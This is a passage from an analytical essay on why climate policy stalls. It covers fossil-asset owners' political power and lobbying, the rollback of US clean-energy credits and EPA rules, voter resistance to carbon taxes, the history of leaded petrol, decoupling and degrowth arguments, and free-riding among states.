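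The people with the strongest reasons to resist climate policy may be those who cannot spread their risks. Hsu (2012) argues in *Physical, Human, and Social Capital as Barriers to Environmental Policy Change* that people defend their skills and social ties as fiercely as they defend machinery. A miner's training may be worth little in another industry, and a town built around one mine may lose friendships and institutions along with jobs if the mine closes. A government can pay the owner of a power station the estimated value of the plant, but Hsu doubts that it can fully compensate a community. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000 that venerates the patron saint of miners, a coal mine and its power plants employ 8,000 people and supply about a fifth of the country's electricity.

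Workers in carbon-intensive industries can also influence government. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger compared climate policy in Norway, Australia and the United States. He found that businesses in these industries usually have influence in right-wing parties, and their unions in left-wing parties. He calls this double representation. An election may change which of them has better access to ministers, but some opponents of costly climate policy keep their access to government whoever wins.

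This broadens the power premise but weakens its link to capitalism, because miners would still have reasons to defend a mine owned by the state or by the miners themselves.

### A contest between two kinds of assets

In 2021 the political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale proposed a theory of climate politics based on what people own. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and conventional car plants, lose value when governments cut emissions. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal houses, fisheries and farms in dry regions, lose value when governments fail to cut them. Most people and companies own some of each. In this theory, the owners who fight hardest over climate policy are those who cannot easily sell or convert their assets.

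Colgan, Green and Hale assume that political power grows with the value of people's assets. Wealthier owners can spend more on lobbying, and officials are reluctant to damage an important industry even if nobody lobbies them. A victory for either side therefore makes its next one easier. A law that closes coal mines leaves fewer mine owners to oppose the next law, while a decade of delay lets companies build more coal plants whose owners will want to keep them. Colgan, Green and Hale expect that as more people face the complete loss of something they depend on, bargaining over costs will become "existential politics", a fight over whose way of life survives.

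The theory explains some behaviour that free riding does not. A country that only wanted to avoid paying for climate policy would be happy for other countries to cut their emissions. Saudi Arabia has instead worked to weaken international climate reports, because it would lose oil sales if other countries acted on them. The theory also allows for political positions to change. Car makers that invest heavily in electric vehicles may start to favour rules they used to oppose. In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement.

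But owners of fossil assets gain more by blocking a climate policy than owners of vulnerable assets gain when it passes. If Congress closed every American coal plant, the owners would lose everything the plants could have earned. A homeowner in Miami would gain very little, because the United States emits only about an eighth of the world's fossil CO2 and the sea will keep rising for decades regardless. Sea walls, insurance and federal disaster aid would protect the homeowner sooner. Florida has a great deal of vulnerable property, yet in 2024 its legislature removed most references to climate change from the state's energy law. Owners of vulnerable assets may therefore remain weak defenders of climate policy even as their losses grow.

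### What Exxon's scientists forecast

ExxonMobil's records show how well one company understood the threat to its assets. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) collected 16 global temperature projections from the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers, dating from 1977 to 2003. They compared each with the temperatures scientists later measured. A projection can be wrong because its author misjudged future emissions rather than the climate's response to them, so they also compared the warming each one implied for a given increase in greenhouse gases.

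Depending on the test, 63–83% of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, close to the warming that has occurred. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and 0% means no better than assuming temperatures would not change. The company's projections averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38–66%.

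In 2000 ExxonMobil nevertheless ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The company denies that it misled the public and says its understanding developed along with everyone else's. The study is strong evidence that the company's managers had access to good forecasts while it publicly emphasised doubt, but weaker evidence that this doubt changed policy. University and government scientists were publishing similar forecasts, so legislators who wanted to know about the danger could have learned about it from them.

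### What lobbying achieves

Between 2000 and 2016, companies and other organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress on climate change, about 4% of all spending on lobbying. Srivastav and Rafaty report that opponents of climate policy spent about ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies. They list other tactics, including offering politicians well-paid jobs after they leave office, threatening to support their rivals, and funding organisations that cast doubt on climate science. In Europe, heavy industry supported the permit system partly to avoid stricter rules, and then secured free permits.

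High spending does not prove that lobbying works, since companies might spend the most on fights they will lose. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) tried to measure lobbying's effect on the climate bill that failed in the Senate in 2010. They compared companies' share prices with the bill's odds of passing on an online prediction market. If a company's shares fell whenever the bill became more likely to pass, investors presumably expected it to hurt the company. Meng and Rode then checked how much the likely winners and losers had spent on lobbying.

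The two sides spent more than $700 million in total on lobbying, but lobbying by companies expected to lose from the bill was more effective per dollar. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. They valued the resulting climate damage at $60 billion on average, many times what the companies had spent.

A reduction of 13 points is large, but the bill would have been far from certain to pass even without lobbying, because it needed 60 of 100 Senate votes during a deep recession. Meng and Rode's method also leaves out influence that companies had acquired earlier, for instance by helping to elect sympathetic senators or by discouraging legislators from introducing some proposals. The effect of corporate power could therefore be larger than their estimate, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure it.

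### Whether clean industry becomes a counterweight

If fossil fuel companies have power because they are rich and well organised, a government could create rich, well-organised companies on the other side. Srivastav and Rafaty call this strategy countervailance and include it in a model of a politician who decides how strict a climate target should be. The politician tries to maximise the satisfaction of four groups:

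W = α[βG_c + (1 − β)F_c] + (1 − α)[φG_b + (1 − φ)F_b]

G_c is the welfare of citizens who favour the policy, and F_c is the welfare of citizens who oppose it. G_b and F_b are the same measures for businesses. The weight α is citizens' influence relative to that of business. Supporters of the policy have a share β of citizens' influence and a share φ of business influence.

Suppose a stricter target raises each supporting group's welfare by 1 and lowers each opposing group's by 1. If citizens and business have equal influence, and supporters have 60% of citizens' influence but only 20% of business influence, W falls by 0.2. The politician then weakens the target, although most citizens want it to be stricter. This could be reversed if clean companies held more than 40% of business influence, or if a political reform gave citizens more than three quarters of total influence.

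The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a large practical test of whether clean industries could counter the political power of fossil asset owners. Official estimates initially put its energy and climate spending at about $370 billion over ten years, mostly through tax credits, including those for clean electricity, electric cars and factories making clean-energy equipment. No Republican voted for the act, but companies announced most of the new factories in Republican districts. Supporters hoped that these districts' representatives would protect the credits. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their colleagues not to abolish them abruptly.

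Nearly all of the signatories then voted for the budget law of July 2025, which cut the credits sharply.

| Support for | Under the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Up to $7,500 for a new car until 2032 | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Rooftop solar panels and heat pumps | Until at least 2032 | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Until at least 2032 | Only for projects that started construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
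| Hydrogen | Projects started by the end of 2032 | Projects started by the end of 2027 |
| Grid batteries, geothermal and new nuclear power | Until at least 2032 | Full credit for projects started by the end of 2033, with restrictions on Chinese suppliers |
| Capturing CO2 | Projects started by the end of 2032 | Kept, with a higher rate when oil companies use the CO2 to extract more oil |

The credits that survived seem to have done so because they had powerful supporters. Oil companies wanted to keep the credit for carbon capture, and electricity companies wanted to keep the ones for nuclear power and batteries. Congress even made producers of coal for steelmaking eligible for a credit meant for clean energy factories. Wind and solar companies had fewer powerful allies, but they persuaded the Senate to drop a proposed new tax on their projects and to give them more time to start construction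 than the House had wanted.

Three years may have been too short a test. Many of the factories were still under construction and did not yet have workers who could lose their jobs. The budget law also contained tax cuts that Republicans wanted for other reasons, and ending the credits helped pay for them. But the outcome is evidence against the hope that money alone will quickly create an opponent as powerful as the fossil fuel industry. In her 2025 book *Existential Politics*, as summarised by the University of Toronto, Green similarly argues that owners of green assets are still too few and too weak politically. She proposes using international tax, finance and trade rules to strengthen them and constrain owners of fossil assets.

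Court rulings on the law's grants have been mixed. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stops the Trump administration from freezing $20 billion of clean energy grants. *Climate Litigation Updates (January 30, 2026)* (Barry and Tigre, 2026) describes another case, in which a different appeals court lifted orders that had protected funding under the same law.

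### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The administration has also attacked the legal basis of American climate regulation. In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it a basis for limiting vehicle emissions under the Clean Air Act. In February 2026 it rescinded this endangerment finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal* (Brasher and Malone, 2026) explains that the agency now reads the relevant section of the Act as covering only pollution with regional effects. If the Supreme Court accepts this reading, a future president could not restore the limits under that section without new legislation.

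The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). The challengers include Massachusetts and 24 other states and territories, a large service workers' union and a trade association for electric transport (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). Courthouse News reported that 25 Republican-led states had joined the case to defend the repeal. The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

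In September the EPA also revoked most of its 2024 limits on power plants' emissions, and health and environmental groups sued within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*). The agency has also proposed ending its remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, estimates that the September repeal could add 7.5 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2047. That would average about 1% of current global fossil emissions a year.

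These repeals closely resemble the policies in Olson's example. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an analysis by the American research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that rolling back the car and power plant standards will cost the public more than five times what it saves. Together with the EPA's proposed weaker limits on other pollutants in car exhaust, the rollbacks would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. The deaths would be scattered across a large population, and few families would know that a regulation could have prevented their relative's death.

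The administration's repeal went further than part of the industry wanted, which suggests that party ideology played a role as well as industry pressure. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, supported rescinding the finding for vehicles but not for stationary sources such as refineries. Federal regulation can help oil companies fight lawsuits. The city of Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county are suing Suncor and ExxonMobil for climate damage under state law, and the companies argue that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, blocks such claims. The Supreme Court heard the case in October. A judge may be less inclined to accept that argument if the Act turns out not to cover greenhouse gases.

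New Zealand's government protected companies more directly. In August 2026, its parliament passed a law that removed climate damage claims against them before the claims could reach trial, according to the Sabin Center's *Climate Litigation*.

### Voters who dislike visible costs

A rival explanation for weak climate policy is that voters do not want to pay for it. France had a carbon tax of €44.60 per tonne in 2018 and planned to almost double it by 2022. The next increase and a separate rise in diesel tax would together have added 6.5 cents to the price of a litre of diesel in January 2019. In November 2018 nearly 300,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts. After weeks of protests the government cancelled the increase, and it has kept the rate there since. Many protesters lived in small towns and needed their cars, and they resented that the government had recently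 abolished most of its wealth tax.

Economists often recommend returning carbon tax revenue to the public. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre (2022) asked a representative sample of French people about a carbon tax that would pay an equal dividend to every adult. Most rejected it. They overestimated how much they would lose, wrongly thought the policy would hurt the poor most, and doubted that it would reduce emissions. When the researchers told opponents that they would gain from the policy, the opponents tended not to believe it.

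From 2019 Canada's federal government charged for the carbon in household fuels and returned most of the money through regular payments, which exceeded what most families paid directly. Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that many Canadians did not know about the payments or underestimated them. The charge rose to C$80 per tonne in 2024, or about 18 cents on a litre of petrol, and the Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, a Liberal who had long advocated carbon pricing, became prime minister in March 2025 and set the charge to zero from 1 April, four weeks before an election.

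He kept the separate carbon price for large industrial plants. These plants pay only for emissions above a benchmark for their industry, so their average cost per tonne is much lower than the official price. Companies had already obtained this concession when the policy was designed, while households had to demand theirs at the polls. The survival of the industrial charge is therefore weak evidence against the view that corporate power is the main obstacle.

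Companies spend money to influence voters, but voters do not always reject policies with visible costs. In 2018 voters in Washington State rejected a carbon charge by 57% to 43%, after oil companies spent about $31 million opposing it. The legislature later introduced a permit system that raised petrol prices. When opponents put its repeal to a vote in 2024, 62% voted to keep it. By then the permits were funding free bus travel for young people and other projects that residents could see.

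Voters' dislike of visible costs explains the fate of fuel taxes better than owners' political power does. It cannot easily explain the repeal of limits on power plants, which few voters noticed. In surveys by Yale researchers, roughly three quarters of Americans say they support regulating CO2 as a pollutant. Owners have the most influence over technical rules that the public does not follow, so governments that regulate power plants instead of taxing drivers may avoid opposition from voters but face it from owners.

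### How leaded petrol lost its defenders

Leaded petrol shows that an industry can defend a dangerous product for decades and still lose. In 1921 a General Motors chemist discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, a forerunner of ExxonMobil, set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the compound. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning that October, and several cities and states banned the fuel. But in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good reason to ban leaded petrol and recommended further research.

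For the next forty years the industry paid for most of that research. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead was naturally present in the body and harmless at ordinary levels, and that critics had to prove otherwise. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe's view in 1965 with evidence that Americans carried far more lead than their ancestors had.

It took more than better science to remove lead from petrol. Car makers decided to fit catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act's limits on exhaust fumes. Leaded petrol quickly ruins these converters, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. The EPA required larger stations to do so from 1974 and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their other petrol. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the EPA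 could act on a serious risk without waiting for proof of harm.

Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. In 1985 the EPA calculated that the benefits of a much stricter limit on lead in petrol would be many times its cost, and within about a year it cut the permitted amount by 90%. It also let refiners trade lead allowances, which gave those with old equipment more time to comply. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Sales continued abroad, helped by a British-based producer that bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq. Algeria was the last country to stop, in 2021.

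Governments banned leaded petrol without ending private ownership of oil or cars, so the power of an industry's owners need not be permanent. The ban succeeded mainly because a larger industry came to need it. Electric car makers and battery companies could play a similar role against oil, but they would face a much stronger opponent. Refiners could replace lead for a cent or two per gallon and go on selling petrol. Oil companies cannot take the carbon out of petrol, and capturing it from millions of exhaust pipes is impractical, so a policy that ended these emissions would also end most of their sales of car fuel.

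## Whether capitalism needs growth, and whether growth can be separated from emissions

A government could defeat the oil lobby, keep investors calm and still miss its climate targets if output grew faster than production became cleaner. According to the growth premise, capitalism makes this likely. The premise fails if a capitalist economy can do without growth, or if it can grow while its emissions fall fast enough.

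### Why growth might be compulsory

Growth here means a rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. The oldest argument that capitalism cannot stop growing is based on competition. A shoe factory that pays out all its profit instead of buying better machines will eventually lose customers to rivals that bought them. But some of the rivals' new sales are ones the factory lost, so every firm can feel pressure to invest even while total sales stay level.

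Some writers argue that interest on debt forces an economy to grow, because borrowers owe more money than they were lent. But a village that borrows its only 100 coins and owes 105 can repay without growth if the lender spends the interest in the village, where the borrowers can earn it back. Mathias Binswanger (2009) found that growth becomes necessary if banks hold back part of their profits instead of spending them. Tim Jackson and Peter Victor (2015) built a more detailed model, in which an economy with interest-bearing debt settled into a stable state without growth.

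Jobs provide a stronger reason to think capitalism needs growth. If workers produce 1.5% more per hour each year and total output stays level, the economy needs 14% fewer hours of work after ten years. Employers could shorten the working week from 40 hours to about 34.5 without cutting weekly pay. If they dismiss workers instead, about one in seven loses their job.

In 1980 the American sociologist Allan Schnaiberg proposed a theory of this problem called the treadmill of production. Firms invest their profits in machines that use more energy and materials but fewer workers. The displaced workers need new jobs and the government needs tax revenue, so unions and ministers join employers in calling for more investment, which brings in more machines. The theory explains why people with opposed interests agree about growth, but it explains less about emissions, because the new machines don't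 have to burn fuel.

James O'Connor's "second contradiction" of capitalism concerns a limit on growth more than a need for it. In the first contradiction, which he took from Marx, firms hold down wages, and workers then cannot afford their products. In the second, firms raise their own costs by damaging soil, workers' health, the climate and other things they rely on. O'Connor thought the resulting crises might push societies towards more planning. Foster objected that firms can profit for a long time while the damage grows, because other people bear most of it. Climate damage so far fits Foster's view better. Insurers have withdrawn from parts of Florida and California, but American company profits have stayed high.

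### Capitalist economies that hardly grew

Japan's output grew by less than 1% a year on average in the three decades after its share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Its output in 2016 was worth about as much in yen as in 1997. Private owners kept their companies, and unemployment never rose much above 5%. Italy remained just as capitalist even though it produced less in 2019 than in 2007.

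These countries did not choose stagnation, and their governments kept trying to end it. Japan's government borrowed until its debt exceeded twice the country's annual output. Both countries could also sell to growing economies abroad, which would be impossible if the whole world stopped growing. Japan also emitted more CO2 in 2007 than in 1990, despite its stagnation.

A planned end to growth might go better. Victor modelled one for Canada, with shorter working hours, more spending on poverty and a carbon price. In his best-known scenario, output per person levelled off around 2028, and by 2035 unemployment had fallen to 4% and greenhouse gas emissions were about 31% below their 2005 level. The model shows that an economy could in principle combine these outcomes, but not that employers and voters would accept the policies.

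Capitalism can therefore probably survive without growth. But capitalist governments treat a lack of growth as a failure, and none has deliberately given growth up. Whether they can meet their climate targets depends mostly on whether growth can be separated from emissions.

### How much growth adds to the task

Decoupling means that output grows faster than emissions. It is relative if emissions still rise and absolute if they fall. The Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya devised an identity that separates the influences on emissions:

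CO2 = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO2 / energy)

Population, GDP and energy cancel out, so the equation is true by definition. It does not show what causes emissions to change, but it does show how quickly production must become cleaner for emissions to fall while the economy grows. The table applies the equation to 2025, using population growth of about 0.8%, output and energy figures from the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, and emissions figures from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

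| Factor | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Population | +0.8% |
| GDP per person | +2.3% |
| Energy per unit of GDP | −1.7% |
| CO2 per unit of energy | −0.9% |
| CO2 emissions from energy | +0.4% |

Output grew by 3.1% and emissions by 0.4%, so emissions per unit of output fell by about 2.6%. That is relative decoupling.

UNEP's strictest path requires a 45% cut by 2035, or about 5.8% a year. (UNEP gives 5.7%, probably because it rounded the 45%.) If emissions must fall by a fraction *m* each year while output grows by *g*, emissions per unit of output must fall by 1 − (1 − *m*)/(1 + *g*) a year. The next table gives the result for both UNEP paths.

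| Growth in output per year | Required yearly fall in emissions per unit of output, below 2°C | The same, lowest overshoot of 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| 1.5% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| −2% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

On the strictest path, ending growth would lower the required annual fall in emissions per unit of output from 8.5% to 5.8%, still more than twice the 2.6% achieved in 2025. If the rate stayed at 2.6%, the world could keep to this path only by shrinking its output by 3.3% a year, or 28% over the decade. Greece lost about a quarter of its output after the 2008 financial crisis, and its unemployment rate reached 27%.

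Growth matters much more on the looser path. The world would have to double its recent rate of improvement with 3% growth, but could almost meet the path at its recent rate with no growth. Ending growth would help a great deal if production kept getting cleaner just as quickly. It might not, because firms that expect no extra sales replace old equipment more slowly. The comparison is also inexact because UNEP's paths cover all greenhouse gases, including methane from farming, while the 2.6% covers only CO2 from energy.

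In *Can we really have green growth?*, the ecological economist Simon Mair makes a similar calculation for the past, asking what would have happened to emissions since 1990 if carbon efficiency had improved as it did but the economy had not grown. They would have fallen by about 40% instead of rising by about two thirds. Mair doesn't conclude that growth should have stopped in 1990, and he thinks that even if the economy stopped growing tomorrow, it would be so large that cleaning it up fast enough would still be an enormous task.

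### Rich countries that cut emissions while growing

Absolute decoupling has become common. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), a report by the British research and campaign group ECIU, examined 113 countries and found that 43 had increased GDP while reducing CO2 emissions between 2015 and 2023, up from 32 in the decade before the Paris Agreement. Those 43 countries produce 46% of the world's output and 36% of its emissions.

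Such counts depend heavily on the definition of decoupling. *World economies’ progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* compared emissions and income per person over a longer period and found a decoupling pattern in 49 countries and none in 115. The 49 include North Korea and Burundi, which are not models of clean growth.

Counting the countries that have decoupled also doesn't show how fast their emissions are falling. *Is green growth happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023) examined 36 high-income countries from 2013 to 2019, between the financial crisis and the pandemic. It counted a country as decoupled if its GDP rose every year and its emissions, including those from making its imports, showed a sustained fall. Eleven countries qualified, among them Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Canada.

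Vogel and Hickel then worked out how long each country would take to cut its emissions by 95% at the same pace. A country that cuts them by 4% a year needs 73 years, and one that cuts them by 0.8% needs about 370. The average for the eleven countries was 223 years. Vogel and Hickel also calculated each country's fair share, by population, of the CO2 that the world can still emit with an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The eleven would emit 27 times their fair share before reaching the 95% cut. To stay within these shares, they would have had to cut emissions by an average of 30% a year by 2025, compared with the 1.6% they achieved.

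This is strong evidence that rich countries were cutting emissions too slowly, but the 30% annual figure depends on a choice about justice as well as on physics. It gives each country an equal share of the carbon budget per person, which countries with high emissions per person use up very quickly. Vogel and Hickel reply that if those countries took more, poorer countries would have to give up part of their own share. They also repeated the test for a 1.7°C limit and found that emissions would have to fall, on average, more than eight times as fast as they had. Britain, one of the best performers, would have had to double its pace by 2025 and triple it by 2030.

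The 223-year figure is also a projection that assumes countries would keep the pace of 2013–19, when electric cars were rare and solar panels cost much more. The UK's emissions fell by 3.1% a year in that period, already faster than UNEP's looser path requires of the world as a whole.

The 1.5°C test is also weaker evidence against growth than it seems. To stay within its share while growing, Britain would have had to reduce emissions per unit of output by 17.4% a year by 2025, compared with about 16% without growth. When a country has that little time left, giving up 2% growth makes almost no difference. Vogel and Hickel would answer that they want to cut particular kinds of production, such as large cars and air travel, and not merely hold GDP level. Those cuts would reduce emissions much faster than output.

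The Cambridge economist Jonathan Aldred argued in 2026 that rich countries can return to safe environmental limits without reducing GDP. GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so a country that spends less on flights and more on wind farms can cut its emissions while its GDP stays the same. Parrique (2026), in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, replies that celebrated cases of green growth, notably Romania and Ireland, are much weaker than they seem. Some of the fall in emissions came from recessions or new forests. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there, so comparing its emissions with its GDP is a poor measure of how cleanly the Irish live.

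### Clean energy against rising demand

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, a team led by the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles meet two thirds of the growth in global energy demand. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that they offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising demand would otherwise add. Le Quéré thinks further acceleration "could turn the tide on global emissions within a few years".

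A rough calculation shows how much acceleration that would take. Energy demand rose by 1.3% in 2025, and emissions would have risen by the same percentage if the mix of fuels had not changed. They rose by about 0.4%, which is consistent with clean technologies offsetting two thirds of the increase. Adding clean technology 50% faster would stop the rise. But to cut emissions by 2.7% a year while demand kept growing at the same rate, clean technologies would have to displace more than four times as much fossil fuel each year as they do now. If demand stopped growing, they would have to displace about three times as much. Reaching the peak that Le Quéré describes would therefore take much less acceleration than meeting the climate targets, and slower growth in demand would make both easier.

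Most of the emissions savings so far come from electricity generation. The IEA estimates that solar panels installed since 2019 avoided 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025 and wind turbines 1.1 billion, but electric cars only 0.1 billion. That year, new renewable and nuclear generation exceeded the growth in electricity demand, and fossil generation fell slightly. University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* warns that this could easily reverse. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA.

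National trends partly support both sides. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall in 2026 by 0.9% in China, 1.3% in the United States, 1.5% in the European Union and 1% in Japan. It projects a 4.4% rise in India, above the country's average of 3.5% a year over the past decade. China matters most, because it produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions and its emissions have roughly levelled off while its economy has kept growing. But this year's oil shock has made emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, with China's oil emissions falling by 4.6%. Carbon Brief puts the change in the world total between a fall of 1.5% and a rise of 0.6%.

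Rich countries' emissions rose by 0.5% in 2025, partly because of a cold winter. The IEA calculates that they would have fallen by 0.5% in normal weather, which is less than a fifth of the yearly cut that UNEP's looser path requires worldwide.

### Imports and rebound effects

A country can appear to decouple growth from emissions by closing its steelworks and buying steel from abroad. *Territorial* emissions leave out the CO2 from making that steel, while *consumption-based* emissions count it against the country that uses the steel. Euronews (2025) notes that some earlier cases of decoupling depended on which measure researchers chose.

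Imports do not explain most of the recent progress, however. Carbon Brief notes that ECIU's 43 countries qualified on consumption-based emissions. The eleven countries in Vogel and Hickel's study did too. Moving factories also cannot reduce the world's emissions per unit of output, because the world as a whole has no imports. But Vogel and Hickel's data leave out emissions from international flights and shipping, farming, and land use.

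Rebound effects occur when efficiency makes energy cheaper to use and people therefore use more. Suppose a new car needs 25% less fuel per kilometre, and its owner responds by driving 10% further. Fuel use falls by 17.5% instead of 25%, so the rebound cancels 30% of the expected saving. Steve Sorrell and colleagues (2009) concluded that the direct rebound for driving and home heating in rich countries is usually below 30%. The effect on the whole economy is larger, because drivers also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to produce. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that economy-wide rebounds may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

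The rebound effect is a good reason to distrust plans that rely mainly on efficiency. It matters less for a switch to clean energy, because driving an electric car further on solar power adds few emissions. A carbon price also counteracts the rebound by keeping fossil energy expensive as equipment improves. The rebound doesn't depend on private ownership, since tenants of a state-owned building would also turn up the heating if better insulation made it cheaper.

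### The case for degrowth

In *Is Green Growth Possible?*, Hickel and Kallis (2019) argued that economies are very unlikely to cut emissions fast enough to meet the Paris targets while they keep growing. The strongest argument for degrowth is that clean technology is essential, but the world would have to build less of it if rich countries used less energy. The same number of solar panels and wind turbines would then replace a larger share of those countries' fossil fuel. Vogel and Hickel add that factories and workers no longer needed to make private jets could make clean equipment.

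They also don't think governments should simply lower GDP. They would shrink production that uses a lot of energy and meets no basic need, naming private jets, mansions, fast fashion and weapons, and expand public transport and home insulation. They would protect living standards through shorter working hours, a public job guarantee and universal services. Poorer countries could keep growing. The effect on GDP would depend on the balance between the cuts and the expansion.

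Studies of energy use support part of this. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020) estimated that the world could provide decent housing, food, healthcare and transport for everyone in 2050 with 60% less energy than it used at the time of the study. Vogel and Hickel cite a scenario in which 30 European countries cut their energy demand by 55% by 2050, with about half of the cut coming from lower consumption. But they concede that even ambitious cuts in demand might not keep the United States or Belgium within a fair share of emissions.

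Kohei Saito, whose first book on degrowth sold more than half a million copies in Japan, thinks such a change requires an end to capitalism. He argues that capitalism makes useful things scarce by turning common resources into private property, so people work and buy more than they need. If communities owned housing, energy and water, he says, people could work less and live well with fewer goods. He would prioritize work such as caregiving, and replace mass production and mass consumption with production that people control democratically.

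Japan's stagnation does not refute Saito, because a recession is different from a deliberate change in what an economy produces. Private owners can tolerate slow sales more easily than a plan to abolish their industry. But Saito's argument then depends on whether democratic planning would lead to such changes.

### Who would have less

Branko Milanovic, an economist who studies global inequality, thinks degrowth is incompatible with ending poverty. In 2021 he calculated that if the world divided its present income equally, each person would have about $16 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. Only 14% of people in Western countries lived on less than that, so the other 86% would have to accept a lower income. If world output stayed level and rich countries refused to give up income, poor countries would have to stay poor.

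Supporters of degrowth can reply that they are not proposing equal incomes, and that people need less money when housing and transport are cheap. Even a less demanding form of redistribution would be extraordinary. Semieniuk and Yakovenko (2020), in *Historical Evolution of Global Inequality in Carbon Emissions and Footprints*, measured inequality in emissions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone emits the same amount and 1 when one person emits everything. Inequality between countries' emissions had fallen for decades but then levelled off at about 0.5. A proposal to cut the emissions of the world's billion highest emitters to the level of the next billion would lower the coefficient to 0.32, and a second proposal, to lift everyone out of extreme poverty, would lower it to 0.27. Semieniuk and Yakovenko concluded that cleaning up the energy supply quickly was more promising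 than relying on so large a fall in inequality.

The American geographer Matt Huber criticises degrowth from the left. In *Climate Change as Class War* (2022), he argues that it appeals mainly to educated professionals who feel guilty about what they consume. He says most workers already struggle to pay their bills, so a movement that promises them less will not win the power it needs to defeat fossil fuel companies. Huber would instead organise workers in the electricity industry and build clean power on a huge scale under public ownership. He agrees with Saito that capitalism is the obstacle, but faults it for holding back useful production.

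Vogel and Hickel's policies would give many workers more services and free time, so Huber's description of degrowth is partly unfair. His political objection is harder to answer, since French voters resisted even a rise of a few cents in the price of diesel. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh (2024) reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and classified almost 90% as opinion instead of analysis.

France has tried one policy of the kind degrowth supporters recommend. In 2020 an assembly of 150 randomly chosen citizens proposed a ban on domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government lowered the limit to two and a half hours. When the ban took effect in 2023, it covered three routes, all of which Air France had already given up in return for state aid during the pandemic.

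## Whether rival states can agree: the ozone treaty and the climate talks

France emits less than 1% of the world's fossil CO2, so even a ban on all its domestic flights would hardly affect its own climate. Other countries would receive nearly all of the benefit, while French travellers and airlines would bear the burden. According to the rivalry premise, states that compete economically and militarily will not accept such burdens while their rivals avoid them. The premise is false if states can make agreements that remove the advantage of staying out, as they did for ozone-depleting chemicals.

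### Free riding between two countries

Suppose two countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 4, and every cut is worth 3 to each country. If both cut, each gets 6 in benefits and pays 4, for a net gain of 2.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| **A does not cut** | A gains 3, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it does not cut, and the same is true for B. So neither cuts, although both would prefer that both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

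Two countries can escape it with a treaty under which each cuts only if the other does. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) examines whether larger groups can do the same when no outside authority can force a country to join. With five countries and the same costs and benefits, only two sign. They gain 2 each, and neither will leave, because the other would then stop cutting too. But a third country gets 6 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so it stays out.

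| Countries | Cost of cutting | Benefit of each cut to each country | Gain to each if all cut | Countries that sign | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 40% |
| 150 | 4 | 3 | 446 | 2 | 1% |
| 150 | 149 | 1 | 1 | 150 | 100% |

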